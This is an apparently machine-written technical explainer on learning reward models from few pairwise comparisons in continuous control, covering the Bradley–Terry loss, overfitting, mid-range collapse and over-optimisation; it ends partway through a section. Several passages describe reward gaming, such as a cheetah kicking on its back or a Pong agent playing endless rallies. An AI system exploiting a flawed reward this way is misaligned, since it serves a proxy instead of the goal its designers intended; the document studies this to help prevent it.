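# Bradley–Terry reward models trained on few comparisons: overfitting, collapse toward mid-range values, and over-optimisation in continuous control

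## How is a reward learned from pairwise comparisons and used to train a controller?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a controller, such as the program that drives a robot's joints, when nobody has written a numerical measure of success. A person watches pairs of short clips of the robot and picks the better clip in each pair. One algorithm uses these choices to fit a reward function, which assigns a number to every moment of behaviour. A second algorithm trains the controller to collect as much of that reward as it can. The version for language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is better known, but the early applications were often in control (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

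Comparing clips takes people time, so researchers try to use few comparisons. A reward model fitted to few comparisons tends to misjudge behaviour unlike the clips people compared. Its values can also cluster near the middle of their range, and a controller optimised hard enough against it can get worse at the real task. These problems all start from a short formula and a training loop that has changed little since 2021.

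### A simulated cheetah

Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMind Control Suite*, published a set of simulated bodies and tasks that preference researchers still use. One body is a two-legged cheetah that can move only in a plane. At each time step the simulator holds a *state*, 18 numbers for the body's positions and velocities, and passes the controller 17 numbers computed from it. The controller returns an *action*, six numbers between −1 and 1 that drive the joints. The rule that turns observations into actions is the *policy*. After each action the simulator issues a *reward* that depends on forward speed $v$ in metres per second:

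$$r(v) = \max(0, \min(v/10,\ 1))$$

A cheetah running at 4 metres per second earns a reward of 0.4 per step, one running backwards earns 0, and one running faster than 10 metres per second earns 1. The *true return* is the sum of these rewards over an episode of 1,000 steps, so it lies between 0 and 1,000. Running at a steady 4 metres per second gives a return of 400. Training algorithms usually maximise a discounted version, $\sum_i \gamma^i r_i$, in which later rewards count for less. With the common discount $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37.

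The reward alone determines what the body learns to do. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) uses the same cheetah for four tasks: running forwards, running backwards, walking forwards and walking backwards.

A person can see which of two cheetahs runs faster without the reward formula, and the method learns from such judgements. A *segment* is a short stretch of states and actions, often 50 steps, and a *comparison* (or label) is one judgement about two segments. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people clips of about 1.5 seconds and told them that the cheetah should move to the right as fast as possible. Labellers could choose either clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell", in which case the program dropped the pair.

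### From choices to a loss

Write $\hat r(s,a)$ for the learned reward, usually a small neural network. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the chance of preferring segment A to segment B depends only on the difference between their summed rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \sum_{t \in A} \hat r(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{t \in B} \hat r(s_t,a_t), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

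The difference $\Delta$ is the *margin*. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the model to Zermelo in 1929 and its formalisation to Bradley and Terry in 1952. In classical use, each object, such as a tennis player, has one strength, and only objects that have been compared get an estimate. Here a network computes the strength from states and actions, so it also gives a value to segments that no one has compared. The controller needs those values, but they are also where the errors will appear.

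Training adjusts the network to minimise the cross-entropy loss, summed over all comparisons:

$$L = -\big[\,y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y)\log P(B \succ A)\,\big]$$

with $y = 1$ if the labeller chose A, 0 if B, and ½ for a tie.

Suppose clip A shows the cheetah running at 4 metres per second and clip B at 3, and the labeller picks A. Partway through training, the network's predicted reward averages 0.30 per step for A and 0.26 for B. Over 50 steps the sums are 15 and 13, so the margin is 2, the predicted probability of A is 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. With the same prediction, the loss would have been 2.13 if the labeller had picked B and 1.13 for a tie.

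The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is $P - y$, here −0.12. All 50 rewards in clip A enter the sum with equal weight, so the loss pushes all of them up equally, and all of B's down equally. A single label carries no information about which steps made the clip better. The network has to work that out from other comparisons, and with few comparisons it may settle on the wrong feature. (The push weakens as the margin grows but never reaches zero for a pair with a clear winner, which is one source of overfitting.)

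Adding a constant $c$ to every per-step reward raises both sums by $50c$, so the margin is still 2. Per-step averages of 0.30 and 0.26 fit the label as well as 7.30 and 7.26, or −0.70 and −0.74. Fang and colleagues state the general result that the comparisons identify the scores only up to an additive constant. The constant cancels only if the segments have equal length; with lengths $k_A$ and $k_B$, the margin would shift by $c(k_A - k_B)$. Christiano and colleagues described the position of the rewards as "underdetermined" and normalised them to zero mean before training the policy, because a constant that doesn't affect how clips are ranked can still change what a policy learns.

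The scale of the rewards does affect the loss. Doubling every reward leaves the ordering of the clips unchanged but raises the margin from 2 to 4 and the probability from 0.88 to 0.98.

Most current systems also bound the network's output. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) passed it through the tanh function, which maps any number to between −1 and 1, to make reward learning more stable. Bai, Zhao and colleagues did the same in *STAR* (2025) for their own method and for every preference-based method they compared it with online. The sum over a 50-step segment then lies between −50 and 50, so the margin between two segments cannot exceed 100. The bound also restricts the constant that can be added to every reward, since the average reward can still be −0.70 but can no longer be 7.30.

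Both groups trained three such networks instead of one. An *ensemble* is a set of reward models that learn from the same labels but start from different random weights, and the controller usually receives the average of their rewards. Christiano's group also gave each member its own resampled copy of the comparisons. Where the members disagree, the existing labels probably don't determine the answer, so a program can ask its next questions about those cases. Lee's group found that choosing questions this way helped on a four-legged walking task but made little difference for the cheetah, and Christiano's group found that it hurt on some tasks.

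### The training loop

Christiano's system ran three processes at once. The first used a policy to generate behaviour and trained it on the current $\hat r$, the second sent pairs of clips to a person to compare, and the third refitted $\hat r$ to all the answers so far. With 700 human labels, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. However, it needed a lot of experience because its policy optimiser learned only from fresh data.

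PEBBLE made the loop cheaper by reusing old experience. With a budget of 1,400 comparisons for the cheetah, it works as follows.

1. For the first 10,000 steps the policy earns reward only for reaching states far from those it has already visited, so that the first clips show varied behaviour.
2. Every 20,000 steps, or about 20 episodes, the program picks 140 pairs of 50-step segments from stored experience and asks for labels.
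3. It refits the three reward networks to all the comparisons collected so far.
4. It relabels every stored step with the new $\hat r$.
5. It updates the controller with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that trains two kinds of network. The *critic* estimates the discounted return that follows an action in a given state. The *actor*, which is the policy, shifts towards actions with high estimates, with a bonus for staying somewhat random.

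Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the budget runs out after ten rounds of questions. Without step 4, the critic would learn from rewards computed by several outdated models, and including this step markedly improved results on the four-legged task. The critic learns by adding the current reward to its own estimate of the next state's value, so an error in $\hat r$ at one time step also raises or lowers the estimated value of the time steps that lead to it.

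With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE matched the performance of soft actor-critic trained on the true reward on the cheetah, a walker and a four-legged robot. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) builds on PEBBLE's loop to handle several labellers of mixed reliability. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) keeps the exploration phase and soft actor-critic but uses a vision-language model for the judging.

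The two main departures from this are *offline* learning and planning. In offline learning, the behaviour comes from a fixed dataset and the controller never tries anything new during training. In planning, there may be no policy training. The controllers in *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) simulate many action sequences at each step, add up $\hat r$ along each one, and act on a weighted average of the sequences that gives more weight to those with higher totals.

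### Teachers, tasks and budgets

In most of these experiments, a program called a *scripted teacher* compares the segments instead of a person. It adds up the true reward over each segment and prefers the larger sum. It answers instantly and, more usefully, the experimenter can measure the result against the true return.

A perfect teacher is also unrealistic. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) builds imperfect ones from the Bradley–Terry formula, with the true reward multiplied by a factor $\beta$. Labels are random when $\beta = 0$ and perfect when $\beta$ is very large. Other variants flip 10% of answers, give more weight to the end of the clip, declare ties, or skip pairs in which neither clip shows anything good. Wrong labels often severely hurt the performance of both PEBBLE and a version of Christiano's method. Ties and skips did not, and on the four-legged task they led to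 better performance than perfect labels.

Human labels come fairly close to scripted ones in performance where researchers have tried both. In Christiano's robot tasks, human labels were between half as efficient and equally efficient, except in one task where they did better. However, each human result came from a single run, and one of the researchers provided the labels for the cheetah task. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones, but some losses were much larger than the average difference, with the score on one walker dataset falling from 108.1 to 90.8.

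A scripted teacher also inherits any flaw in the benchmark's reward. Lee's group found that a walker trained on the hand-written reward reached the maximum score while using only one leg, so a scripted teacher would have accepted that gait. It took 200 human choices to get the walker to use both legs.

Three benchmarks supply most of the tasks. The DeepMind suite covers locomotion, and performance is measured by true return. Meta-World has 50 manipulation tasks for one simulated arm, such as opening a drawer, and performance is measured by success rate. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) documents two incompatible versions of Meta-World's rewards, one peaking near 1,200 per step on a pick-and-place task and a newer one running from 0 to 10. A scripted teacher bases its preferences on that reward, so the version can affect the labels too. *PAWS* (2026) uses a variant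 of Meta-World with random goals and starting positions.

D4RL, the third, is a collection of fixed datasets for offline learning. On some of its tasks, a controller does nearly as well with a meaningless reward because the data already contain good behaviour. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) therefore keeps only tasks where replacing the reward with zeros or a constant average lowers performance by more than 20%. A good D4RL score from a study without such a filter is weak evidence that the learned reward is good.

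As for how few labels count as few, budgets vary a great deal:

| Study | Task | Comparisons | Teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano and colleagues | Eight simulated robotics tasks | 350 to 1,400 | Scripted; human at 700 |
| Lee and colleagues (PEBBLE) | Cheetah, walker, four-legged robot | 400 to 1,400 | Scripted |
| Lee and colleagues (PEBBLE) | Meta-World | 2,500 to 50,000 | Scripted |
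| Lee and colleagues (PEBBLE) | New behaviours, such as a backflip | 50 to 200 | Human |
| Bai and colleagues | Cheetah | 100 | Scripted |
| Bai and colleagues | Meta-World, sweeping an object into a hole | 4,000 | Scripted |
| *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* | Walker | 500 to 5,000 | Scripted, several experts |
| *Goodhart in the Planner* | Three Meta-World tasks | Up to 2,000 | Scripted, 86–88% correct |

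Bai and colleagues call feedback limited when there are fewer labels than a controller needs to match soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. This threshold depends on the task, so 4,000 labels can be too few for the arm while 1,400 can be more than enough for the cheetah. In practice, the range of interest is about 50 to a few thousand labels.

At the low end, a hundred comparisons of 50-step segments cover at most 10,000 steps, or 1% of a million-step training run. A network with roughly a hundred thousand weights is therefore trained on only a hundred labels, most of which simply record which of two clips was preferred.

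### Overfitting and over-optimisation

*Overfitting* and *over-optimisation* are different problems, though the literature often conflates them. A reward model overfits when it predicts its training comparisons better than new ones. Over-optimisation occurs when training the controller further on the learned reward raises the learned return while the true return falls. Bai et al. first separate the overfitted reward model from the agent that exploits it, but later use "reward over-optimization" for the reward model's overconfidence.

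Overfitting can be detected without training a controller, by checking the reward model's predictions on comparisons kept out of training. Christiano et al. held out a fraction $1/e$ of the data, about 37%, for each ensemble member, and tuned a penalty on the network's weights until the held-out loss was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. To detect over-optimisation, one must train a controller and track its return under both the learned and the true reward, which requires access to the true reward.

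An overfitted reward may do little harm if the policy stays close to behaviour that the labels cover. However, a reward can order held-out pairs correctly and still produce a bad policy. Suppose that in every labelled pair, including the held-out ones, the faster cheetah also swings its legs more widely. A network that rewards leg swing and ignores speed will order all these pairs correctly. The optimiser may then find a policy that makes the cheetah lie on its back and kick. Held-out accuracy stays perfect because no held-out pair includes this behaviour.

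Christiano and colleagues saw something similar when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. The learned reward captured only part of the true one, and maximising it could produce bizarre behaviour. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. The experiment changed the timing of the comparisons but kept the held-out check, which did not prevent the problem. They concluded that labelling has to continue while the policy learns. A budget of 100 comparisons spread over a million steps allows very little labelling during training.

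## Why does a Bradley–Terry model overfit when comparisons are few?

A reward model with a hundred thousand weights and a hundred labels would probably overfit under any loss function. If the model can order every training pair correctly, the Bradley–Terry loss also keeps falling as the reward margins between preferred and rejected options grow, so no finite reward function minimises it.

### A loss with no minimum

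If the labeller chose clip A, then $y = 1$ and the loss reduces to

$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta) = \log(1 + e^{-\Delta})$$

The slope with respect to the margin, $P - y$, is then $-\sigma(-\Delta)$. The margin depends on the network's weights $\theta$ through the 100 per-step rewards in the two clips, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\sigma(-\Delta)\Big[\sum_{t \in A} \nabla_\theta \hat r(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{t \in B} \nabla_\theta \hat r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

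The term in brackets is the change in the weights that widens the margin fastest. The factor in front of it scales each training step. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.018 at a margin of 4 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10.

Suppose some setting of the weights orders every training pair correctly. If the network's last layer is linear and its output is unbounded, doubling that layer's weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss on every pair. Each further doubling lowers the loss again, and the total approaches zero but never reaches it.

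Statisticians call comparison data *separated* if some set of unequal scores agrees with every result, and say the results *overlap* if no such set exists. When each object has its own score, a finite best fit exists only if the results overlap. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* sets out this theory, which goes back to Albert and Anderson's 1984 work on logistic regression. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, extended the theory to arbitrary choices of pairs and to contests with a near-certain winner, both of which affect whether a finite estimate exists.

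Overlap requires conflicting labels, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A small set of labels on mostly different clips rarely contains such a cycle. A flexible model can also fit labels that are wrong. A linear reward on $d$ features can fit any labels on $d$ comparisons whose feature differences are linearly independent, and a neural network is much more flexible.

A perfect scripted teacher guarantees separation. Its labels agree with the true reward by construction, so any model that can represent the true reward can order all of them, whether there are a hundred or a million. More labels then help to determine which features the reward should favour, but they never determine how large it should be. (Ties are an exception, because the loss on a tied pair is lowest at a margin of exactly zero.)

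Li and Xu (2026) point out in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* that when data remain separated, the regulariser mostly determines how large the estimate is in the direction along which it would otherwise diverge. In a robot's reward model, the penalty on the weights, the number of training passes and the tanh function at the output limit the size of the rewards, so a finite estimate is not evidence that the labels determined it.

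The tanh bound still leaves plenty of room for overconfidence. A margin of 10 already corresponds to a predicted probability of 99.995%, and it takes an average difference of only 0.2 per step. (STAR, by contrast, limits the margin itself during training.)

Overly large margins increase the loss on new pairs, even when accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model orders 90% of held-out pairs correctly and has the same absolute margin on all of them. The held-out loss is lowest, at 0.33, when the margin is 2.2, because the predicted probability then matches the accuracy. At a margin of 5 the loss is 0.51, and at 10 it is 1.00.

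If every reward grew by the same factor, the same policy would still have the highest learned return. But the growth is uneven, and it can be most misleading where labels are scarcest.

### One upset in a three-armed bandit

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows this with a *bandit*, a decision problem with a single state and a few actions, called arms. Arm 1 has a true reward of 1, and arms 2 and 3 each have a true reward of 0. The labeller follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so arm 1 beats either of the others with probability $e/(1+e)$, or about 0.73. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of arm 1 with arm 2 and a single comparison of arm 1 with arm 3.

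Arm 1 wins about 731 of its 1,000 contests with arm 2, and arm 2 wins the other 269. Because each arm wins some contests, the loss is lowest at a finite estimated gap, $\log(731/269)$, which is almost exactly the true gap of 1.

Arm 3 appears in only one comparison, so the data cannot contain both a win and a loss for it. If arm 1 wins, which happens with probability 0.73, the best-fitting gap between arms 1 and 3 is plus infinity. This is badly wrong, but harmless to a policy that would have avoided arm 3 anyway. If arm 3 wins, which happens with probability 0.27, the best-fitting gap is minus infinity, and a policy that maximises the learned reward always chooses arm 3 and earns 0 instead of 1. The other 1,000 labels do not prevent this because they contain no information about arm 3.

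The problem can persist however large the dataset is. Zhu and colleagues consider $n$ comparisons, each of which has probability $1/n$ of involving the neglected pair, and prove that for any $n$ above 500 the chance of this failure is at least 9%. (The neglected pair comes up exactly once with probability about 0.37, and multiplying by 0.27 gives 0.10.) If the neglected pair instead received a fixed share of the labels, the estimates would converge to the true rewards as the number of labels grew.

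More arms make an upset more likely. If ten bad arms each met arm 1 once, there would be about a 96% chance that at least one of them would win, and one false winner is enough to mislead the optimiser. A robot controller can choose among far more than ten behaviours. A network doesn't score these behaviours independently, so there are fewer separate chances for an upset, but each wrong label also affects the scores of similar behaviours.

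### Stopping early and smoothing the labels

Training takes a while to reach this bad solution. If all three arms start with equal rewards, one step of gradient descent gives each arm a reward proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the unlucky case, this difference is 731 − 270 = 461 for arm 1, −462 for arm 2 and 1 for arm 3. Arm 1 is far ahead despite the upset, and arm 3 overtakes it only if training continues. This is consistent with results in language models, where a reward model's held-out loss can start to rise after a single pass through the data.

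Stopping after one step creates a different problem. Arms 2 and 3 are equally bad, but arm 3 scores far higher than arm 2 because it has appeared in only one comparison. An excellent arm with one win would look just as mediocre as arm 3.

*Iterative data smoothing* tries to keep the protection while training for longer. After each pass through the data, the algorithm first updates the reward model in the usual way and then moves every label part of the way towards the model's own prediction:

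$$y_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,y_i + \beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(a_i) - \hat r(a_i')\big)$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_i'$ are the two arms in comparison $i$, and $\beta$ controls how fast the labels move. Suppose $\beta = 0.7$ and the model still predicts 0.5 for some pair. A label of 1 becomes 0.65 after one pass and 0.545 after two, so it then pushes the two rewards apart only weakly.

The method depends on how fast the rewards change relative to the labels. The rewards of a pair change at a rate proportional to how often the pair occurs, whereas all labels move at the same rate $\beta$. The rewards of a common pair therefore reach the right gap before its labels have moved much, while the label of a rare pair drifts towards ½ when its rewards are still almost equal. Training also has to stop at the right time. Zhu and colleagues' analysis shows that the process settles only when the gap is zero for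 every pair, so smoothing for too long would erase what the model had learned from the common pairs.

In simulated bandits with 60 comparisons and 10 or 20 arms, ordinary training overfitted, and policies optimised hard against its rewards got worse. Smoothing led to the best arm, but this test used only one random seed. A second experiment used language reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on labels from a larger reward model that stood in for the true reward. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, and a policy trained on the resulting reward model started losing true reward within a few thousand steps. With smoothing, the true reward kept rising.

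The transfer to robots is uncertain because Zhu and colleagues used a large validation set to find the best checkpoint and returned to it after each pass. A project with 100 labels can't set aside a validation set that large. Robot segments also rarely recur, so smoothing would have to rely on the features that segments share to distinguish common segments from rare ones.

### One label for a hundred steps

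Each label in control compares two sums of 50 or more rewards, whereas a label in the bandit compares just two rewards. The labeller chooses between the two clips without reporting any of the individual rewards. That choice carries at most one bit of information, and less if it was predictable. PEBBLE's 1,400 comparisons for the cheetah therefore carry at most 1,400 bits about the rewards of up to 140,000 time steps.

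Many reward functions can fit such labels equally well. Suppose that early in training every clip shows the cheetah stumbling for 10 steps and running for 40. Adding 0.60 to the true reward for every stumbling step and subtracting 0.15 for every running step makes each clip gain 6 and lose 6, so every margin and every loss stays the same.

| Reward function | Per step, stumbling at 1 m/s | Per step, running at 3.5 m/s | Sum over the clip | 1,000 steps of stumbling | 1,000 steps of running |
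| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | 0.10 | 0.35 | 15 | 100 | 350 |
| Altered | 0.70 | 0.20 | 15 | 700 | 200 |

A controller trained on the altered reward would learn to stumble all the time. More clips with the same mixture of running and stumbling would not reveal the error, however many there were, but a clip with more stumbling and less running could. Labelling during training helps partly because new clips will show the extra stumbling once the controller has begun to do it.

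A network rules out some alternative reward functions because it tends to give similar values to similar states. This does less to prevent overfitting when the states look different, as stumbling and running do, because the network can easily give them different values.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, measure this ambiguity with a ratio. For two candidate reward functions $r$ and $r'$, they divide the expected sum of squared differences between per-step rewards by the expected squared difference between total rewards. The larger the maximum of this ratio over candidate pairs, the less the totals reveal about per-step rewards. In the stumbling example, the numerator is $10 \times 0.60^2 + 40 \times 0.15^2 = 4.5$ and the denominator is zero, so the ratio is infinite.

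Ren and Xie also calculate how much more data is needed to learn from a fixed dataset without per-step rewards. Let $H$ be the number of steps in an episode and $\varepsilon$ the acceptable shortfall in return. The known lower bound on the number of episodes grows as $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ when there is a reward at every step. With only one noisy total per episode, the requirement grows as $H^4/\varepsilon^2$, and they prove that no algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. Their hardest case has two actions, good coverage and no randomness in the dynamics, so the extra factor of $H$ comes only from adding up the rewards. Their guarantee for Bradley–Terry comparisons grows with $H$ in the same way, multiplied by constants that depend on the comparison model.

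All of this assumes that value adds up over time. If an episode counts as a success only when every step succeeds, the number of episodes needed can grow as $2^H$. A person judging whether a robot arm completed a delicate task may well reason this way, although the Bradley–Terry model assumes a sum.

### How the error shrinks with more labels

For a linear reward, we can derive how fast the estimate improves as comparisons are added. Let $\hat r(s,a) = \hat\theta^\top \phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of $d$ features, such as speed and leg swing. For comparison $i$, let $x_i$ be the sum of the features over one segment minus the sum over the other. The margin is then $\hat\theta^\top x_i$, so fitting the reward is ordinary logistic regression on the differences $x_i$ (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*).

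Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give the following bound for $n$ comparisons, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n x_i x_i^\top$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the vector of true weights and $C$ is a constant. The error halves when the number of labels quadruples, and it grows with the square root of the number of features.

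Because the norm is weighted by $\Sigma$, the squared left-hand side is the average of $\big((\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top x_i\big)^2$ over the labelled pairs, which is the mean squared error of their margins. For a new pair with feature difference $z$, the bound on the margin's error is multiplied by $\sqrt{z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z}$. This factor is large when $z$ points in a direction that the labelled pairs barely cover.

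Suppose leg swing varies a tenth as much as speed across the labelled pairs and is uncorrelated with it. The bound on the leg-swing weight is then ten times looser than the bound on the speed weight, and making it as tight would take a hundred times as many labels. If the cheetahs' leg swing is instead exactly proportional to their speed, $\Sigma$ has no inverse, and the bound gives no information about how the reward divides between the two.

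The constant $C$ also depends on how informative the comparisons are. A comparison carries the most information about the size of a gap when either side could win, and very little when the winner is almost certain. This information is measured by $P(1-P)$, which falls from 0.25 at a margin of 0 to 0.00005 at a margin of 10. Zhu and colleagues keep $C$ finite by assuming limits on the features and the weights, which also rules out the divergence described earlier. Li and Xu drop the limit on the estimate and derive how many labels are enough for a finite best fit to exist with high probability, a number that depends on which pairs the labeller sees. They still assume that no true probability comes too close to 0 or 1, which is false for a perfect scripted teacher.

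Even when the bound holds, the resulting policy can still be poor. Zhu and colleagues construct problems in which choosing the action with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 of reward on average for every $n$ above 1. The highest estimate can be wrong even when the average error over the labelled pairs is small, as happened with arm 3.

The bound is of little direct use for a neural network because it assumes fixed features, whereas a network learns its features from the same few labels. Replacing $d$ with the number of weights makes the bound too large to be informative. With 100,000 weights and 100 labels, the square root is about 32, while the rewards lie between −1 and 1. The bound also assumes a dataset collected beforehand. In PEBBLE's loop, each new batch of clips comes from a policy trained on the previous reward model, so earlier errors influence which behaviour gets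 labels.

### What theory says about neural networks

In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out that comparisons are scarce, then prove a convergence result for networks. Estimating a separate score for each of $N$ items from random pairs takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons. A public ranking of 130 chatbots used 1.7 million comparisons, so each chatbot appeared in more than 26,000 on average. Reward models usually get $N/2$, because each item appears in only one pair. One round of PEBBLE's questions for the cheetah has this form, with 140 comparisons of up to 280 segments. The network can learn from so few comparisons only because it estimates one function of the features instead of a separate score for each segment.

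Their theorem limits the gap between the predicted and the true preference probabilities. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound shrinks as

$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta + d}}$$

where $d$ is now the number of inputs to the network, $\beta$ measures the smoothness of the true preference probabilities (it is unrelated to the $\beta$ in label smoothing), and $\alpha$ is a second regularity constant. The theorem measures the gap with a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that caps each term, because one overconfident mistake could otherwise make the total infinite.

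The rate is slow when there are many inputs. The cheetah's reward network receives 17 observations and 6 actions, so $d = 23$. With $\beta = 2$ and $\alpha = 1$, the exponent is −4/27, and halving the bound takes about 108 times as many labels. This is a worst case over all sufficiently smooth functions. The cheetah's true reward is much simpler because it depends only on speed, but the network would have to learn that from the labels.

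The theorem also holds only for a sufficiently large $n$ and requires training to come close to the lowest possible loss within a restricted family of networks. It therefore shows that the method is sound with plentiful data, but does not guarantee that it works with 100 labels. A corollary bounds differences in reward. As in the linear case, this bound becomes very loose for pairs with a near-certain winner, because it has $P(1-P)$ in the denominator.

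Sun and colleagues also argue that a language model only needs to pick the best response, so any reward that preserves the order of responses will do. This doesn't carry over to control, where the rewards for each step are added up. For example, two steps worth 0.5 each have a larger sum than two steps worth 0.9 and 0, at 1.0 against 0.9. Squaring every reward preserves the order of the individual steps, but the sums become 0.5 and 0.81, so the second pair now has the larger sum. When a controller adds up rewards, the gaps between them therefore have to be right as well as their order.

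### Growing norms in language reward models

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of reward models to find the source of the growing margins. Its evidence is from language models trained on 51,200 comparisons, so it can suggest but not confirm a mechanism in continuous control.

A language reward model computes a long vector for each response, called the *hidden state*, and multiplies it by a final vector of weights $W$ to get the reward. The margin between the chosen response and the rejected one is therefore

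$$\Delta = \|W\| \cdot \|h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}\| \cdot \cos\psi$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between $W$ and the difference of the hidden states. Training can enlarge any of the three factors. Hong and colleagues found that the length of $W$ stayed close to its initial value of 1. The distance between the hidden states grew throughout training and became more variable, with a growing tail of extreme values. They argue that this dispersion is the main reason why accuracy keeps rising on familiar prompts and responses but stalls or falls on new ones. They call the problem over-optimisation, although what they describe is overfitting of the reward model.

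Their remedy, *batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation*, adds a penalty to the loss for each batch $\mathcal{B}$ of comparisons:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda\Big(\frac{1}{2|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{B}} \big(r_{i,\text{chosen}} + r_{i,\text{rejected}}\big)\Big)^2$$

The penalty pulls the average reward in the batch towards zero, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. With the penalty, the hidden states became less dispersed, and the reward models did better on unseen prompts and responses. For models with 8 billion parameters, accuracy on the harder tasks of the RM-Bench benchmark rose by more than 5% compared with the plain loss.

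The results support the remedy more strongly than the explanation. The penalty acts only on the average reward, so two responses with rewards of 50 and −50 incur no penalty, despite a margin of 100. It directly fixes the additive constant that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves free, but it can affect the spread of the hidden states only indirectly, through the weights that all responses share. In a robot's reward model, the tanh function would keep the rewards bounded, but its inputs could still grow in the way Hong and colleagues observed.

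## Why do the learned rewards bunch in the middle of the range?

In *mid-range collapse*, learned rewards bunch near the centre of their possible range, so good and bad behaviour get similar values. A tanh output allows any reward between −1 and 1, but a network can fit all its comparisons using only a small part of that range. For example, a cheetah running at 4 metres per second might get 0.03 per step, and one lying on its back −0.03. The same network can also have margins that grow without limit, although the two faults seem hard to reconcile.

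### Measuring the bunching

The quickest check is a histogram of the learned rewards over all the steps a controller visits. A collapsed reward produces one narrow peak near zero. Two peaks near −1 and 1 indicate a different fault: training has made the outputs so large, positive or negative, that the tanh function flattens the differences within each group.

A narrow peak can also be correct, because a controller that always runs at about 4 metres per second earns nearly the same true reward at every step. A researcher therefore has to compare the spread of the learned rewards with the spread of the true ones, in the same units. For the cheetah, this means mapping the learned range of −1 to 1 onto the true range of 0 to 1 and then dividing one standard deviation by the other. It also helps to plot learned return against true return and fit a line. The slope of that line equals the ratio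 of the spreads multiplied by the correlation, so either a small spread or a weak correlation can make it low. Two invented reward models, applied to a cheetah at four steady speeds, separate these cases:

| Speed (m/s) | True return | Learned return, model A | Learned return, model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 485 | 200 |
| 2 | 200 | 495 | 400 |
| 3 | 300 | 505 | 100 |
| 4 | 400 | 515 | 300 |
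| Spread relative to the true return | | 0.1 | 1 |
| Slope | | 0.1 | 0 |

Model A has collapsed, although it orders all four speeds correctly. Model B's values span as much of the range as the true reward does, but they are unrelated to speed.

The result depends on how the units are matched. Rescaling both returns to the same observed minimum and maximum would make model A identical to the true reward and hide the collapse. A perfect scripted teacher's labels don't determine a correct scale, so mapping range onto range is only a convention. If the teacher instead errs according to the Bradley–Terry formula with factor $\beta$, its labels do determine the scale. The learned margins should then be $\beta$ times the true ones, and a slope below $\beta$ indicates shrinkage.

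Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, propose a related measure, the Pearson distance correlation. Across many pairs of items, it correlates the size of the true difference with the size of the predicted difference. Model A would get a perfect score of 1, because a correlation doesn't depend on scale. The measure can't detect uniform shrinkage, but it can detect when a model compresses large differences more than small ones.

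### The nearest thing to a direct measurement

No study of robot control seems to have published measurements of mid-range collapse under that name, so the case for it rests mostly on the loss function and on indirect evidence. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) come closest in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained reward models on 500 comparisons of 25-step segments from a Meta-World task in which the arm closes a box, and plotted each segment's estimated reward against its true reward. Ordinary training on independent pairs separated good segments from bad ones less clearly than training on pairs drawn from ranked lists, and its estimates correlated less with the true reward.

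The plots show the segments used for training, so separation was poor even where the model had labels. However, the plots cover only one task, and Choi and colleagues rescaled both rewards to run from 0 to 25. If they rescaled using the observed minimum and maximum, the plots can't show uniform shrinkage.

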